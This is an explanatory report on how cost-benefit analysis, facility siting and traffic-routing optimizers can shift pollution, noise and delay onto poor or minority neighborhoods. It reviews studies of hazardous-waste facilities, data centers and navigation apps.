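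Regulators leave harms out of totals too. When EPA (2026), the federal environmental regulator, assessed a rule on gas turbines, it estimated compliance costs of $19.4 million for 2025 to 2032 and savings for operators, mostly on fuel, of $53.2 million to $106.4 million. The more efficient turbines behind those savings emit more nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone. EPA estimates that the rule as a whole will increase nitrogen oxide emissions by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 but reduce them by 15 to 296 tons by 2032, and its net saving leaves out the value of these changes. The agency has stopped pricing the benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision", according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental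 Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that this leaves an analysis of industry's costs alone. The estimates are uncertain, but any software that minimizes such a total treats the missing figure as zero, which is a much worse estimate than an imprecise one.

Pricing pollution does not protect Low unless the price differs between neighborhoods. If the planner charges every truck $3 for health harm, Low costs $12, Mid $13 and Hill $15, so Low still gets 600 trucks. A $30 charge would give the same result, because adding the same amount to every neighborhood does not change their order. A uniform price per ton of pollution also fails to protect Low when trucks emit about the same amount on each route, and if the detour around Low is longer, it adds more to the cost of the detour.

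Federal transport appraisals use one national value for nitrogen oxides, which Caltrans (2026) lists as $19,958 per ton. Caltrans's own model has three regional categories, with values from $15,100 to $69,200. Regional values help compare projects in different parts of the state, but two neighborhoods in the same region still get the same figure, even if one has many elderly residents with lung disease.

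Discounting gives less weight to harms that occur later. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) brought back the federal benefit-cost rules of 1992, and the Department of Transportation now tells applicants to discount at 7%. At that rate, an illness 20 years from now counts 26% as much as the same illness today, compared with 46% at the 4% rate in California's model. Fuel and drivers' wages are paid immediately, so a high discount rate favors the route with lower driving costs.

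### Cheap land, cheap homes and cheap time

Some prices, most obviously the price of land, are lower in poor neighborhoods for reasons that have nothing to do with how much a burden hurts. Riesenberg tells applicants to include land purchases in a project's capital cost. If a new truck road requires buying 40 homes, they cost $6 million in a neighborhood where homes sell for $150,000 and $18 million where they sell for $450,000. With travel time valued at $21.80 an hour, the route through the expensive neighborhood would have to save about 550,000 more hours to make up the difference, even before discounting.

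Taxpayers do save the $12 million, and a planner who ignored that would waste public money. But the price paid for a house goes to its owner. A tenant who has to move gets none of it, and neither do the neighbors who stay beside the road.

Measuring damage by property value also shifts the burden toward poorer neighborhoods. If noise cuts the value of nearby homes by 5%, it does $7,500 of damage to a $150,000 home and $22,500 to a $450,000 one, though both families hear the same trucks. An optimizer that minimizes lost property value will therefore put the noise beside the cheaper homes. Planners who rank flood defenses by the value of the buildings they save will likewise favor areas with more expensive buildings.

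The third price is the dollar value placed on people's time. If an analyst bases it on each person's own income, richer people's delays get more weight. Federal guidance values an hour of local personal travel at half of hourly household income. If New York applied that rule tract by tract, an hour would be worth about $10.70 in the poorest fifth of its tracts and $43.75 in the richest fifth. A plan that added four hours of delay for residents of the poorest tracts to save one hour for residents of the richest would then lower the total cost.

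White's guidance rules this out for local trips by requiring analysts to use the national median income, which gave $13.60 an hour in 2015 dollars, rather than local incomes. Time spent walking or waiting outside a vehicle counts double, which helps people who depend on buses. For long trips, however, the values do reflect travelers' incomes. An hour of personal travel between cities was valued at $19.00 by car, bus or ordinary train, but $36.10 by plane or high-speed rail, because air passengers are richer and have shown that they will pay for speed.

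The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance for the Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (1997) presents the case for letting willingness to pay set the values. In this argument, public investment exists to get the most benefit from the money the government takes out of the private economy, and other programs exist to help the poor. If low-income travelers would pay little to save time, lower fares might help them more than faster trips. The department still adopted a single value for local travel because it lacked the evidence to justify separate ones.

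The point about fares holds when the same travelers would get either the lower fare or the faster trip. It is much weaker when one neighborhood gets the time savings and another gets the delay, since nobody in the delayed neighborhood gets a cheaper fare in return. Planners could offset the tilt with distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. Economists disagree about these weights. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the nine reviewers of a 2023 White House revision thought its changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised.

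### The Summers memo

The best-known statement of this logic is *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), which suggested that the World Bank, where Summers was chief economist, should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. Summers gave three reasons. First, the cost of pollution that damages health depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so it is lowest where wages are lowest. On this basis he called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". Second, the first increments of pollution probably do little harm, so countries with clean air could take more with little damage. Third, people care more about a clean environment as they get richer.

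According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), Summers signed the memo, but it was written by Lant Pritchett, an economist on his staff who was criticizing a draft bank report that claimed free trade would bring environmental benefits to developing countries. Pritchett says he meant the passage as an ironic aside in a seven-page memo, and that someone removed the context before the passage reached the press. Summers later called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

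In the invented city, pricing illness by lost wages has the same effect as the undercount. Many of Low's residents are retired and have no earnings to lose, so a planner who used this method could easily put Low's harm below $4 a truck, and the optimizer would send it 600 trucks. Federal transport appraisals avoid this problem for deaths by valuing every life at the same $13.7 million. But if the memo is right that the first increments of pollution do less harm than later ones, the cheapest plan steers new trucks away from neighborhoods that already have many.

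Some economists seriously defend the memo. In *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*, Johnson argues that poor and rich people face different risks and sensibly make different choices. Someone close to starving may accept a polluted workplace for higher pay, because hunger and unsafe water are greater dangers. Both countries can therefore gain when one takes in the other's dirty industry on terms it has agreed to.

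This defense depends on consent and payment. Hausman and McPherson (2006), in *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers*, accept that a transfer of pollution with compensation can leave both sides better off, and point out that one without compensation cannot. Cost-benefit analysis would apparently favor the uncompensated transfer because the winners gain enough to pay the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose Low's residents would pay only $4 to avoid a truck that does them $6 of harm. Moving that truck from Hill to Low saves its operator $3 and spares Hill's residents $2, so the move passes the cost-benefit test by $1. If the operator and Hill's residents paid Low's residents $4.50, everyone would come out ahead by their own valuation, but a routing program doesn't make that payment.

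The $4 is a doubtful measure of harm, partly because people with little money cannot offer much to avoid anything. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, add that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. A resident who does not know that diesel exhaust damages the heart may offer nothing to keep it off her street, and a planner who relied on her offer would record zero harm.

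## Were hazardous sites put in poor neighborhoods, or did poor people move in later?

In the invented city, the software sent trucks through Low because driving there was cheap. Companies and officials made similar choices without software when they decided where to put landfills, incinerators and chemical plants. In the United States, poor and minority people tend to live near these sites in disproportionate numbers. There are two possible reasons. Companies may have put the sites where poor or minority people already lived, which is called disparate siting. Or the sites may have come first, after which residents who could afford to leave did so and falling house prices drew poorer people in, which is called demographic change after siting.

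Data from a single date cannot show whether a site was put in a poor neighborhood or poor people moved in later. Suppose a waste plant opened in 1975, and in the 2000 census 40% of its neighbors were poor. The area may have been 40% poor when the plant opened, or it may have been 15% poor and become poorer later. Researchers therefore need to know who lived there when the plant opened and how the area changed afterwards. They also need data from the decades before, because an area that was already getting poorer might have continued to do so without the plant.

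The distinction matters for optimizers because software could repeat planners' decisions to put hazardous sites disproportionately in poor neighborhoods. But even a plan that created no disparity at first could develop one over twenty years as people moved.

### The national studies

The first national studies to test both explanations over time looked at commercial facilities that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste, and found little support for either explanation. Oakes, Anderton and Anderson (1996) used three censuses to compare census tracts containing a facility with other tracts that had similarly high industrial employment, and found no systematic siting in minority or poor communities. Been and Gupta (1997) found that a tract's share of Black residents did not affect its chance of getting a facility in the following decade, and that poorer tracts were less likely to get one.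 The only sign of racially disparate siting they found was for Hispanic residents in 1970. Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, review both studies and suspect that they missed the disparity because they counted only the residents of the tract that contained the site.

Mohai and Saha (2015) tested this suspicion in a companion paper. Of 413 facilities operating in 1999, they studied the 319 that opened between 1966 and 1995, because many earlier opening dates were unreliable. They estimated who lived within 3 kilometers of each one at the census closest to its opening and compared these residents with people who lived outside those areas. They then followed the same places through every census from 1970 to 2000.

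In all six five-year periods, the circles had a smaller share of white residents at the time of siting than the areas outside them. Poverty rates, incomes and property values followed similar patterns. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only the tract that contained each facility, the gaps mostly disappeared. For facilities that opened between 1966 and 1970, those tracts had a slightly larger share of white residents than the rest.

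The sample could exaggerate disparate siting because it includes only facilities that lasted until 1999. If residents of richer areas were better at getting facilities closed, the sample would be missing some of the sites that companies put there.

### How the map unit changes the answer

The tracts that contain these facilities range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles. About 71% of the facilities are within half a mile of the edge of their tract, and 49% are within a quarter of a mile. Counting only the host tract's residents can therefore leave out a family across the street from a facility but include someone 40 miles away in a large rural tract. This is an example of the areal-unit problem, in which changing the map unit used to add up data, such as a tract or a circle, can change a result even though no person or facility has moved.

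A small example shows how much the result can depend on the area counted as near a site. An invented city has 100,000 residents, 20% of them poor. A waste plant stands just inside the boundary of a large tract with 4,000 residents, 400 of them poor. Across the boundary is a small, crowded tract with 6,000 residents, 2,400 of them poor. A 3-kilometer circle around the plant covers half of the large tract and all of the small one. A 5-mile circle covers both tracts and another 50,000 people, 9,000 of them poor.

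| Who counts as a neighbor | Neighbors | Poor neighbors | Share poor among neighbors | Share poor in the rest of the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the host tract | 4,000 | 400 | 10% | 20.4% |
| Residents within 3 kilometers | 8,000 | 2,600 | 32.5% | 18.9% |
| Residents within 5 miles | 60,000 | 11,800 | 19.7% | 20.5% |

An analyst could truthfully report that the plant is in a well-off area, a poor one, or one close to average. The best unit matches how far the harm travels, so noise from a loading dock calls for a much smaller circle than smoke from a chimney. Mohai and Saha chose 3 kilometers because earlier researchers had found effects on health, property values and quality of life at least that far away.

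The circle method also assumes that people are spread evenly across each tract, so if a circle covers half of a tract's land, the analyst gives it half of the tract's people. This overcounts neighbors if most residents live outside the circle. According to the companion review, Mohai and Saha got consistent results in their earlier work on hazardous-waste facilities whether they built the circles from zip codes, tracts or smaller block groups, which suggests that the error is usually small for circles of this size.

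Studies can also disagree because they use different comparison groups. Oakes and colleagues compared host tracts with other industrial places, which tests whether poor or minority areas got more facilities than similar industrial areas did. Mohai and Saha compared the circles with everywhere else, which tests who ended up living near the waste. If officials zoned land beside Black neighborhoods for industry in the 1930s, a comparison limited to industrial areas would leave out the effect of that decision. But the comparison group cannot explain all of the disagreement, since most of the disparity in Mohai and Saha's own data disappeared when they switched from circles to host tracts.

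### Did the neighbors change afterwards?

After the facilities in the national study opened, white residents moved out of the surrounding neighborhoods while Hispanic and Asian residents moved in, and the racial gap between these neighborhoods and other areas generally widened. The number of Black residents changed little around most facilities, though it rose around those that opened in the late 1980s.

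Around facilities that opened after 1975, however, the white and Hispanic shares of the population had begun to change before the opening and continued in the same direction afterward. Around those that opened in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the change had begun by 1970. Mohai and Saha conclude that changing neighborhoods attracted the facilities, and that the facilities did not cause the change.

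This is reasonable but not conclusive. The earliest census in the study is from 1970, so there is no prior trend for the neighborhoods around the 81 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1975. Around those that opened between 1976 and 1980, white residents appear to have left faster after 1980. The researchers judged the trends from plots, without a matched group of neighborhoods that received no facility, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

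Pastor, Sadd and Hipp (2001) came to the same conclusion about Los Angeles after examining areas within a quarter of a mile and within a mile of hazardous-waste facilities. They found that minority residents were overrepresented there before the facilities arrived, and found no evidence that poor or minority people tended to move in afterwards. Neighborhoods where one minority group was replacing another were also more likely to get a facility, even when the total minority share stayed the same.

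The best support for demographic change comes from tracking people instead of places. Pais and colleagues (2014) used a long-running US survey to track Black and white households' moves between 1991 and 2007. White households that moved often tended to move to tracts with progressively less industrial air pollution, while Black households that moved often tended to move to tracts with more. The difference remained after they adjusted for income and other socioeconomic factors. A history of Gary, Indiana, found that exposure to particulate pollution was fairly equal across classes and races in 1950, but that Black and low-income residents bore more of it by 1980, after affluent white residents had moved away. So people's moves can create a disparity, even though siting explains more of the pattern around hazardous-waste facilities.

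Hunter and colleagues (2003) found no link between hazardous sites and migration out of US counties. This is weak evidence about neighborhoods, because a family can leave a neighborhood without leaving the county.

### Cheap land, weak opposition and race

Researchers offer three main explanations for why hazardous sites are placed disproportionately in poor and minority neighborhoods. The economic explanation is that companies want cheap land near roads and workers, and poor and minority people often live in such places. The political explanation, known as the path of least resistance, is that companies avoid places where residents can strongly oppose them. The racial explanation is that companies or officials target minority areas or follow zoning and housing patterns that earlier discrimination created. These explanations overlap, since discrimination can lower land prices and weaken residents'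 political power.

If cheap land fully explained where facilities go, race should no longer predict their locations once researchers account for property values. Mohai and Saha tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a tract changes the odds that it is near a new facility while the others stay fixed. They counted a tract as near if at least half of its area was within 3 kilometers. Besides race and property values, the model included college education and two groups of occupations. The table shows which characteristics raised or lowered these odds at the 5% level of statistical significance.

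| Years of opening | Facilities | More Black residents | More Hispanic residents | More Asian residents | Lower property values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 26 | Lower odds | Higher odds | Not included | No clear link |
| 1971–75 | 55 | Lower odds | No clear link | Not included | No clear link |
| 1976–80 | 88 | Higher odds | Higher odds | Higher odds | No clear link |
| 1981–85 | 68 | Higher odds | Higher odds | No clear link | Higher odds |
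| 1986–90 | 58 | No clear link | Higher odds | Higher odds | Higher odds |
| 1991–95 | 24 | No clear link | No clear link | Higher odds | Higher odds |

Property values mattered only from 1981 onward, so cheap land alone poorly explains the earlier facilities. In five of the six periods, a larger share of at least one minority group raised the odds of getting a facility. The exception was 1971–75, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that race remained a significant predictor throughout all the periods. A larger share of Black residents raised the odds only from 1976 to 1985, when about half of the facilities opened.

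Race and property values had effects of similar size on where facilities opened between 1981 and 1985. A tract had about 21% higher odds of being near a new facility if its Black share was ten percentage points higher, and about 25% higher odds if its average property value was $10,000 lower.

The regression's results probably look more certain than they are, because a single facility in a dense city can have many tracts around it, and those tracts are not independent cases. The model also leaves out industrial zoning, railways, highways and existing factories. If officials had once put industrial zones beside minority neighborhoods, a company that was only looking for industrial land might therefore appear to be choosing by race. The companion review calls this side-effect discrimination, because the later decision can produce an unequal result without any intent to discriminate.

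Evidence for the path-of-least-resistance explanation is less direct. In four of the six periods, tracts with more professionals and managers had lower odds of getting a facility, even after the researchers controlled for property values. These residents may know more about lawyers and planning boards, but they also have higher incomes, and the study did not measure opposition. Facilities also tended to open in changing neighborhoods, which fits this explanation because turnover can weaken local organizations and scatter their leaders. In Los Angeles, areas with few homeowners were more likely to get a facility.

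The best support for the political explanation comes from Michigan. Saha and Mohai (2005), in *Historical context and hazardous waste facility siting*, studied sitings from 1950 to 1990 and found no significant racial, socioeconomic or housing disparities for facilities that opened before 1970, but clear disparities after that. Companies presumably wanted cheap land in both periods, so something else must have changed. Saha and Mohai point to rising public fear of toxic waste, which grew further after the scandal at Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside buried chemicals. Affluent white communities began to fight new facilities, and companies turned to places with less power to refuse.

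Nationally, the disparity in siting was largest around 1980 and smaller around 1990. Mohai and Saha ask whether the environmental justice movement, which campaigned against such siting, helped to reduce it. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Housing patterns and environmental law were changing in the same years, and a disparity is harder to detect if only a few facilities opened in the early period.

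The national regressions include race, education, occupation and property values, but not the share of elderly residents, so they cannot show whether companies sent hazardous waste to neighborhoods where more elderly people lived.

### Signals that software could also follow

People chose these sites, but a company's two main motives, low cost and weak opposition, are both easy to build into an optimizer. An objective that includes land prices already steers burdens toward cheaper neighborhoods, and opposition can be included as an expected delay.

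Suppose a city must choose between two sites for a waste transfer station. Land and construction cost $20 million at Site A and $20.5 million at Site B. Past projects near A took 24 months to get through hearings and lawsuits, compared with 4 months near B, and each month of delay costs $100,000. The total is $22.4 million at A and $20.9 million at B, so software that minimizes total cost chooses B, even without any information about income, race or age.

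Delay costs money, so including it is not an arithmetic mistake. But the figure measures how well residents can resist the station, not how much it would harm them. If residents near B work evening shifts and cannot attend hearings, the software counts their absence as a $2 million saving. Using the same expected delay for both sites would make A $500,000 cheaper.

A program that learns from past approvals could pick up the same signal without an explicit price on delay. If facilities used to go to neighborhoods with high turnover and few homeowners, a model trained to predict which sites will succeed would rate such neighborhoods highly. Each new approval would then become another training example.

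### Who lives near data centers?

Researchers can study the same questions with data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, while many are still being built. The answers so far differ by income and race, and between existing and planned sites.

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) matches 5,105 data center campuses to census tracts. The campuses include sites that companies have announced but not yet built, some of which may never open.

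| Tracts | Average of tract median incomes | Share poor | Non-Hispanic white | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With data centers opening 2010–2023 | $95,216 | 14% | 50% | 8% |
| With data centers opening 2024–2025 | $112,908 | 9% | 55% | 22% |
| With data centers planned for 2026–2030 | $91,608 | 11% | 60% | 41% |
| Without data centers from the period | about $85,700 | 14% | 58% | about 23% |

Unlike the hazardous-waste facilities, the data centers are in tracts that are richer than average in all three periods. The researchers conclude that data centers do not systematically go to areas with more non-white residents. However, in their data, the tracts where data centers opened between 2010 and 2023 were 50% white, compared with 58% elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. Tracts with planned sites have a larger share of white residents than other tracts.

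The study counts only residents of the host tract, the method that hid most of the disparity around hazardous-waste facilities. It also uses 2020 population data for every site, including data centers that opened in 2011 or will open in 2029. This was done so that changes over time would reflect only where companies were building, but it means the figures cannot show whether the people living near older data centers were there first.

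*Redlining in the Age of AI* (November 2026), a report from the Multiracial Democracy Project at George Washington University Law School, covers more than 5,200 data centers and found a much stronger racial pattern. *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) reports that majority-Black neighborhoods are about twice as likely to have a data center, majority-Hispanic neighborhoods 2.6 times as likely, and majority-Asian neighborhoods 4.2 times as likely.

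The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a large difference in rates can produce a small difference in averages. For example, a region might have 1,000 tracts that are 90% white and 100 tracts that are 10% white. If 2% of the whiter tracts and 4% of the others have a data center, the average white share is 77% in tracts with a data center and 83% in tracts without one. This six-point gap is close to the eight-point gap that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found for data centers that opened between 2010 and 2023.

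Part of the difference in rates may arise because data centers are mostly in or near cities, where fewer residents are white. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* describes a study of 4,283 data centers, 97.5% of which were inside metropolitan or smaller urban areas. That figure is compatible with the large rural share among planned sites, since official metropolitan areas are made of whole counties and can include farmland. Comparing urban tracts only with other urban tracts would help separate race from city location, but residents near the sites would face the same noise and exhaust whatever the reason for the difference.

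EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* examined people living within one mile of these facilities. The communities tended to have a higher share of people of color than the national median, but usually did not have disproportionately low incomes. They also had above-median levels of fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel pollution, though this does not show that the data centers caused it. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide*, the analysis covers only about 10% of US data centers, so the result may not hold for the rest.

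The choice of distance also matters here. Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans live within 5 miles of an operating data center. A group that large is likely to differ less from everyone else than a group living within a smaller radius would.

Living near a data center is also only part of the burden. Most of the pollution that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues put a dollar value on comes from the power plants that supply data centers, and their estimates don't show who breathes it. Other data centers have power sources on site. In Memphis, the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI had illegally used 35 methane gas turbines, according to the Center for Health Journalism. The data center is a few miles from Boxtown, a historic neighborhood that is 90% Black, where half of households earn less than $37,000.

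The evidence about opposition is more direct for data centers than for the older waste facilities. ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) cites figures from Zoned Out, a tool built by Harvard researchers. Communities that got a public hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, while those without one were about 60% people of color. Projects that had a hearing were blocked 66% of the time, and those without one were approved 80% of the time.

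These figures fit the path-of-least-resistance explanation, but the hearing itself may not stop a project. Residents who are organized enough to demand a hearing may also be organized enough to win without one. A case in South Carolina shows the sequence more clearly. Mahoney reports in *After a white town rejected a data center* that, after the rejection, developers looked at a Black area near the ACE Basin, a protected wetland.

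A data center in Augusta, Georgia, shows why the order of events still matters. Officials first authorized it in 2022 without a public hearing. Zakiya Mabery, who lives a ten-minute walk away, said she would never have bought her home had she known about it, according to a Capital B story that ABC News republished. Two-thirds of the people who have moved into her new housing development since she did are Black. A later census would record a largely Black community beside a data center, though many of its residents arrived around or after the time officials approved it. They did not move there for homes that the data center had made cheap, and some may not have known it was coming.

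The average tract where a data center is planned for 2026 to 2030 has 383 people per square kilometer, compared with 1,534 for tracts that got one between 2010 and 2023. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues suggest that small rural governments may have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with large companies. These places could get bad terms even if their residents are neither poor nor mostly minority.

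## Do optimized routes and traffic signals burden disadvantaged neighborhoods?

Unlike a landfill or a data center, traffic can move to another street within a day if a navigation app or a signal plan changes. Researchers have therefore studied routing and signals mostly in simulation, where they can test different objectives on the same day of traffic.

### The fastest route for each driver or for everyone

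Traffic reaches user equilibrium when no driver can save time by switching to another route. Navigation apps push traffic toward this state because they direct each user to the fastest route. System-optimal routing instead assigns routes to minimize the total travel time of all drivers, even if some drivers would be faster on another route.

Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town each morning. The highway takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. A long residential street takes 20 minutes however many cars use it. At user equilibrium, all 1,000 drivers take the highway, which then also takes 20 minutes, so nobody would save time by switching. Their total driving time is 20,000 minutes. The total is lowest, at 17,500 minutes, when 500 drivers move to the street and the highway takes 15 minutes. No driver is worse off, but residents of the street now live with 500 more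 cars each morning, and an objective based only on total driving time does not count the effect on them.

System-optimal routing can also take traffic off a residential street. Suppose the street is a narrow shortcut that takes 12 minutes when empty and one more minute for every 10 cars, while the highway always takes 20 minutes. If drivers choose their own routes, 80 cars will take the shortcut, but total travel time is lowest with 40. System-optimal routing moves traffic away from whichever road slows down most with each extra car, which may or may not be the road with homes along it.

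The usual formula for travel time on real roads multiplies the empty-road time by 1 + 0.15 × (flow ÷ capacity)⁴. A trip on a road filled to capacity takes 15% longer than on an empty one. But an extra car on that full road also delays the others, so it adds 1.75 times the empty-road time to the total for all drivers. A system-optimal planner therefore starts moving drivers off a busy highway well before they would leave on their own.

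### Four Bay Area cities

*Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane, 2021) compares three routing strategies in San Jose, Oakland, San Francisco and Concord. The researchers simulated a full day of travel in the region, about 19 million trips, once at user equilibrium, once with routes that minimized total travel time and once with routes that minimized total fuel use.

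A school counted as near a busy road if a road within 250 meters carried more than 25,000 vehicles a day. Disadvantaged tracts were identified with a regional index that combines eight factors, including low income, minority residents, older residents, disability and households without a car. The last column of the table is the miles driven in those tracts divided by the miles driven in the whole city.

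| City and routing strategy | Daily miles on neighborhood residential streets | Hours of delay on those streets | Schools near busy roads | Share of city's miles in disadvantaged tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose, user equilibrium | 846,000 | 62 | 22 | 39% |
| San Jose, least total time | 862,000 | 41 | 25 | 38% |
| San Jose, least total fuel | 1,922,000 | 900 | 50 | 35% |
| Oakland, user equilibrium | 471,000 | 32 | 17 | 55% |
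| Oakland, least total time | 493,000 | 24 | 19 | 55% |
| Oakland, least total fuel | 1,383,000 | 1,085 | 50 | 59% |
| San Francisco, user equilibrium | 1,104,000 | 620 | 32 | 30% |
| San Francisco, least total time | 1,152,000 | 351 | 31 | 30% |
| San Francisco, least total fuel | 1,628,000 | 922 | 32 | 30% |
| Concord, user equilibrium | 96,000 | 1 | 0 | 18% |
| Concord, least total time | 96,000 | 1 | 0 | 18% |
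| Concord, least total fuel | 144,000 | 4 | 1 | 18% |

Minimizing total travel time cut citywide delay by between 32% in Concord and 56% in San Francisco. The burden on residents was fairly small, since miles driven on residential streets rose by at most 5% and delay on those streets fell or stayed the same.

Minimizing fuel use did far more damage, nearly tripling the miles driven on Oakland's residential streets and more than doubling them in San Jose. Fuel use in San Jose fell by 36%, but total delay rose by 82%.

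The size of this effect is probably due largely to the fuel formula. The formula gives the lowest fuel use per mile at a steady speed of about 24 miles an hour, assuming its speeds are in kilometers per hour, which best fits the study's fuel totals. Under the formula, a car at 65 miles an hour uses almost three times as much fuel per mile as one at 24. Most real cars are most efficient at speeds considerably higher than 24, and on residential streets they also have to stop and start. Kuncheria and colleagues acknowledge that their fuel results are very sensitive to the formula, which uses a single average speed for each road.

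The safety figures for fuel routing are also misleading. Estimated highway accidents in San Jose fall from 4,793 a year to 170, but the researchers had no estimate for accidents on local roads, where much of the traffic went.

In San Jose, minority schools were more likely than others to be near busy roads under every routing strategy. The study defines these as schools where at least 75% of students are Black, Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander or Native American. They make up 22% of the city's schools but 41% of the schools near busy roads at user equilibrium, 48% when routes minimize total travel time and 46% when routes minimize total fuel use. At user equilibrium, roughly 17% of minority schools were near a busy road, compared with roughly 7% of other schools. Minimizing fuel use raised these shares to about 43% and 14%. The study's definition of a minority school does not consider income,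 so some of these schools may serve well-off families.

The journal version, *Socially-aware evaluation framework for transportation*, concludes that all three strategies expose disadvantaged neighborhoods to disproportionate traffic. This is clearest in San Jose, where disadvantaged tracts have 32% of the population but 39% of the miles and 54% of the delay at user equilibrium. The 2021 paper reports a similar excess in San Francisco and Concord. For Oakland it gives the tracts' share of traffic but not their share of the population, so the excess there is harder to judge.

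The excess already exists under user equilibrium, the closest of the three strategies to what drivers do now. Kuncheria and colleagues attribute it to disadvantaged communities being near highways. Changing the objective barely altered these tracts' share of the miles, except that fuel routing lowered it in San Jose and raised it in Oakland, where their share of the delay also rose from 50% to 62%. So highway location explains most of this disparity, and routing can make it somewhat better or worse.

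Miles driven are also a rough measure of harm. A mile on a highway behind a sound wall counts the same as a mile past front doors, and the measure does not distinguish trucks from cars.

### When everyone follows the same app

Millions of drivers take the route their phone suggests. *Navigation Services Amplify Concentration of Traffic and Emissions in Our Cities* (2024) simulates what happens as more drivers do so in Milan, Rome and Florence. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues took trips from GPS traces of private cars in the morning peak and collected routes for them from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. In each run, between 0 and 100% of drivers followed one service, and the rest took the fastest route with random errors added to imitate how people really choose.

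When everybody followed the service, route diversity, measured as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used, fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 10 to 14% in Rome and 4 to 7% in Milan, depending on the service. It fell because a service tends to give the same route to everyone making the same trip. At lower adoption, up to somewhere between a quarter and half of drivers, diversity rose slightly, by at most about 1%.

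Carbon dioxide emissions followed a different pattern, which depended on how busy the roads were. In light traffic the services mostly reduced emissions, by 7 to 11% in Milan at full adoption. In heavy traffic the best level of adoption varied by city:

| City, heavy traffic | Adoption with the lowest emissions | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 70–80% of drivers | about 27% lower |
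| Milan, Google Maps and TomTom | 100% | 19–22% lower |
| Milan, Bing Maps and Mapbox | 60–70% | about 12% lower, with much of the gain lost beyond that |
| Rome | 20–70%, depending on the service | about 3% lower on average |

In Rome, four of the six routing options increased emissions once too many drivers used them: Bing Maps by 9.1%, Mapbox by 4.6%, Google Maps by 2.2% and TomTom's fastest route by 0.5%. TomTom's eco-routing option followed a similar trend. A route that saves fuel for one driver may not save any if thousands of others take it too.

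Cornacchia and colleagues write that routing services can disproportionately burden certain areas. They present evidence that the services concentrate traffic but did not test who lives on the busier roads, so whether disadvantaged neighborhoods bear more of the burden remains open. Their map of Milan shows traffic moving toward highways and the edge of the city, which would reduce traffic on some residential streets and increase it for people living beside the ring roads.

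Counting used segments is also a crude measure, because a street with one car counts as much as a street with a thousand. The size of the drop depends on how erratic the researchers assumed non-app drivers were.

The simulation probably exaggerates how uniform the routes would be, because the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic so that the services would not react to real jams outside the simulation. An app with live data would start sending drivers elsewhere once the road it recommended most filled up. But this rerouting can overload small streets. In 2017, apps sent so many drivers from jammed highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways.

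### Routes chosen for scenery or safety

Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017) found in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?* that what a route is optimized for can make a large difference to which neighborhoods get the traffic, so traffic does not always shift toward poorer ones. They computed routes for about 5,000 random trips in each city they studied, and for real taxi trips in San Francisco and New York. For each trip they compared the fastest route with alternatives, including a scenic one and one that avoids crime.

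The scenic program generated up to 1,000 of the fastest routes between two points and picked the prettiest, judging each place by the words people attached to photos and tweets from there. The crime-avoiding program kept routes out of the 10% of census tracts with the most crime per unit of area, except on highways running through them. The table shows the average median household income of the areas where traffic rose and of those where it fell, compared with the fastest routes.

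| Routing objective | Trips | Income where traffic rose | Income where traffic fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | San Francisco, taxi | $97,639 | $92,135 |
| Scenery | San Francisco, random | $93,579 | $99,039 |
| Scenery | New York, taxi | $91,737 | $88,209 |
| Scenery | New York, random | $56,885 | $55,902 |
| Avoiding crime | San Francisco, taxi | $76,660 | $59,279 |
| Avoiding crime | San Francisco, random | $87,352 | $72,566 |
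| Avoiding crime | New York, taxi | $91,870 | $98,779 |
| Avoiding crime | New York, random | $59,110 | $60,338 |

For taxi trips, scenic routing moved traffic toward richer areas in both cities. For random trips, it did the opposite in San Francisco and made no significant difference in New York. Johnson and colleagues consider taxi trips arguably more representative of real traffic. But New York's taxi trips mostly run through places much richer than the city as a whole, so the result there compares rich areas with slightly richer ones. A city that tested only one set of trips could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which neighborhoods would get the extra traffic.

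Routing around high-crime areas shifted traffic to areas with incomes at least about $15,000 higher in San Francisco, but toward somewhat poorer areas in New York. It isn't clear that less traffic helps the avoided neighborhoods. In San Francisco the largest drop was in the Tenderloin, a poorer district near downtown, where fewer passing cars would mean less noise and exhaust but perhaps also fewer customers for its shops.

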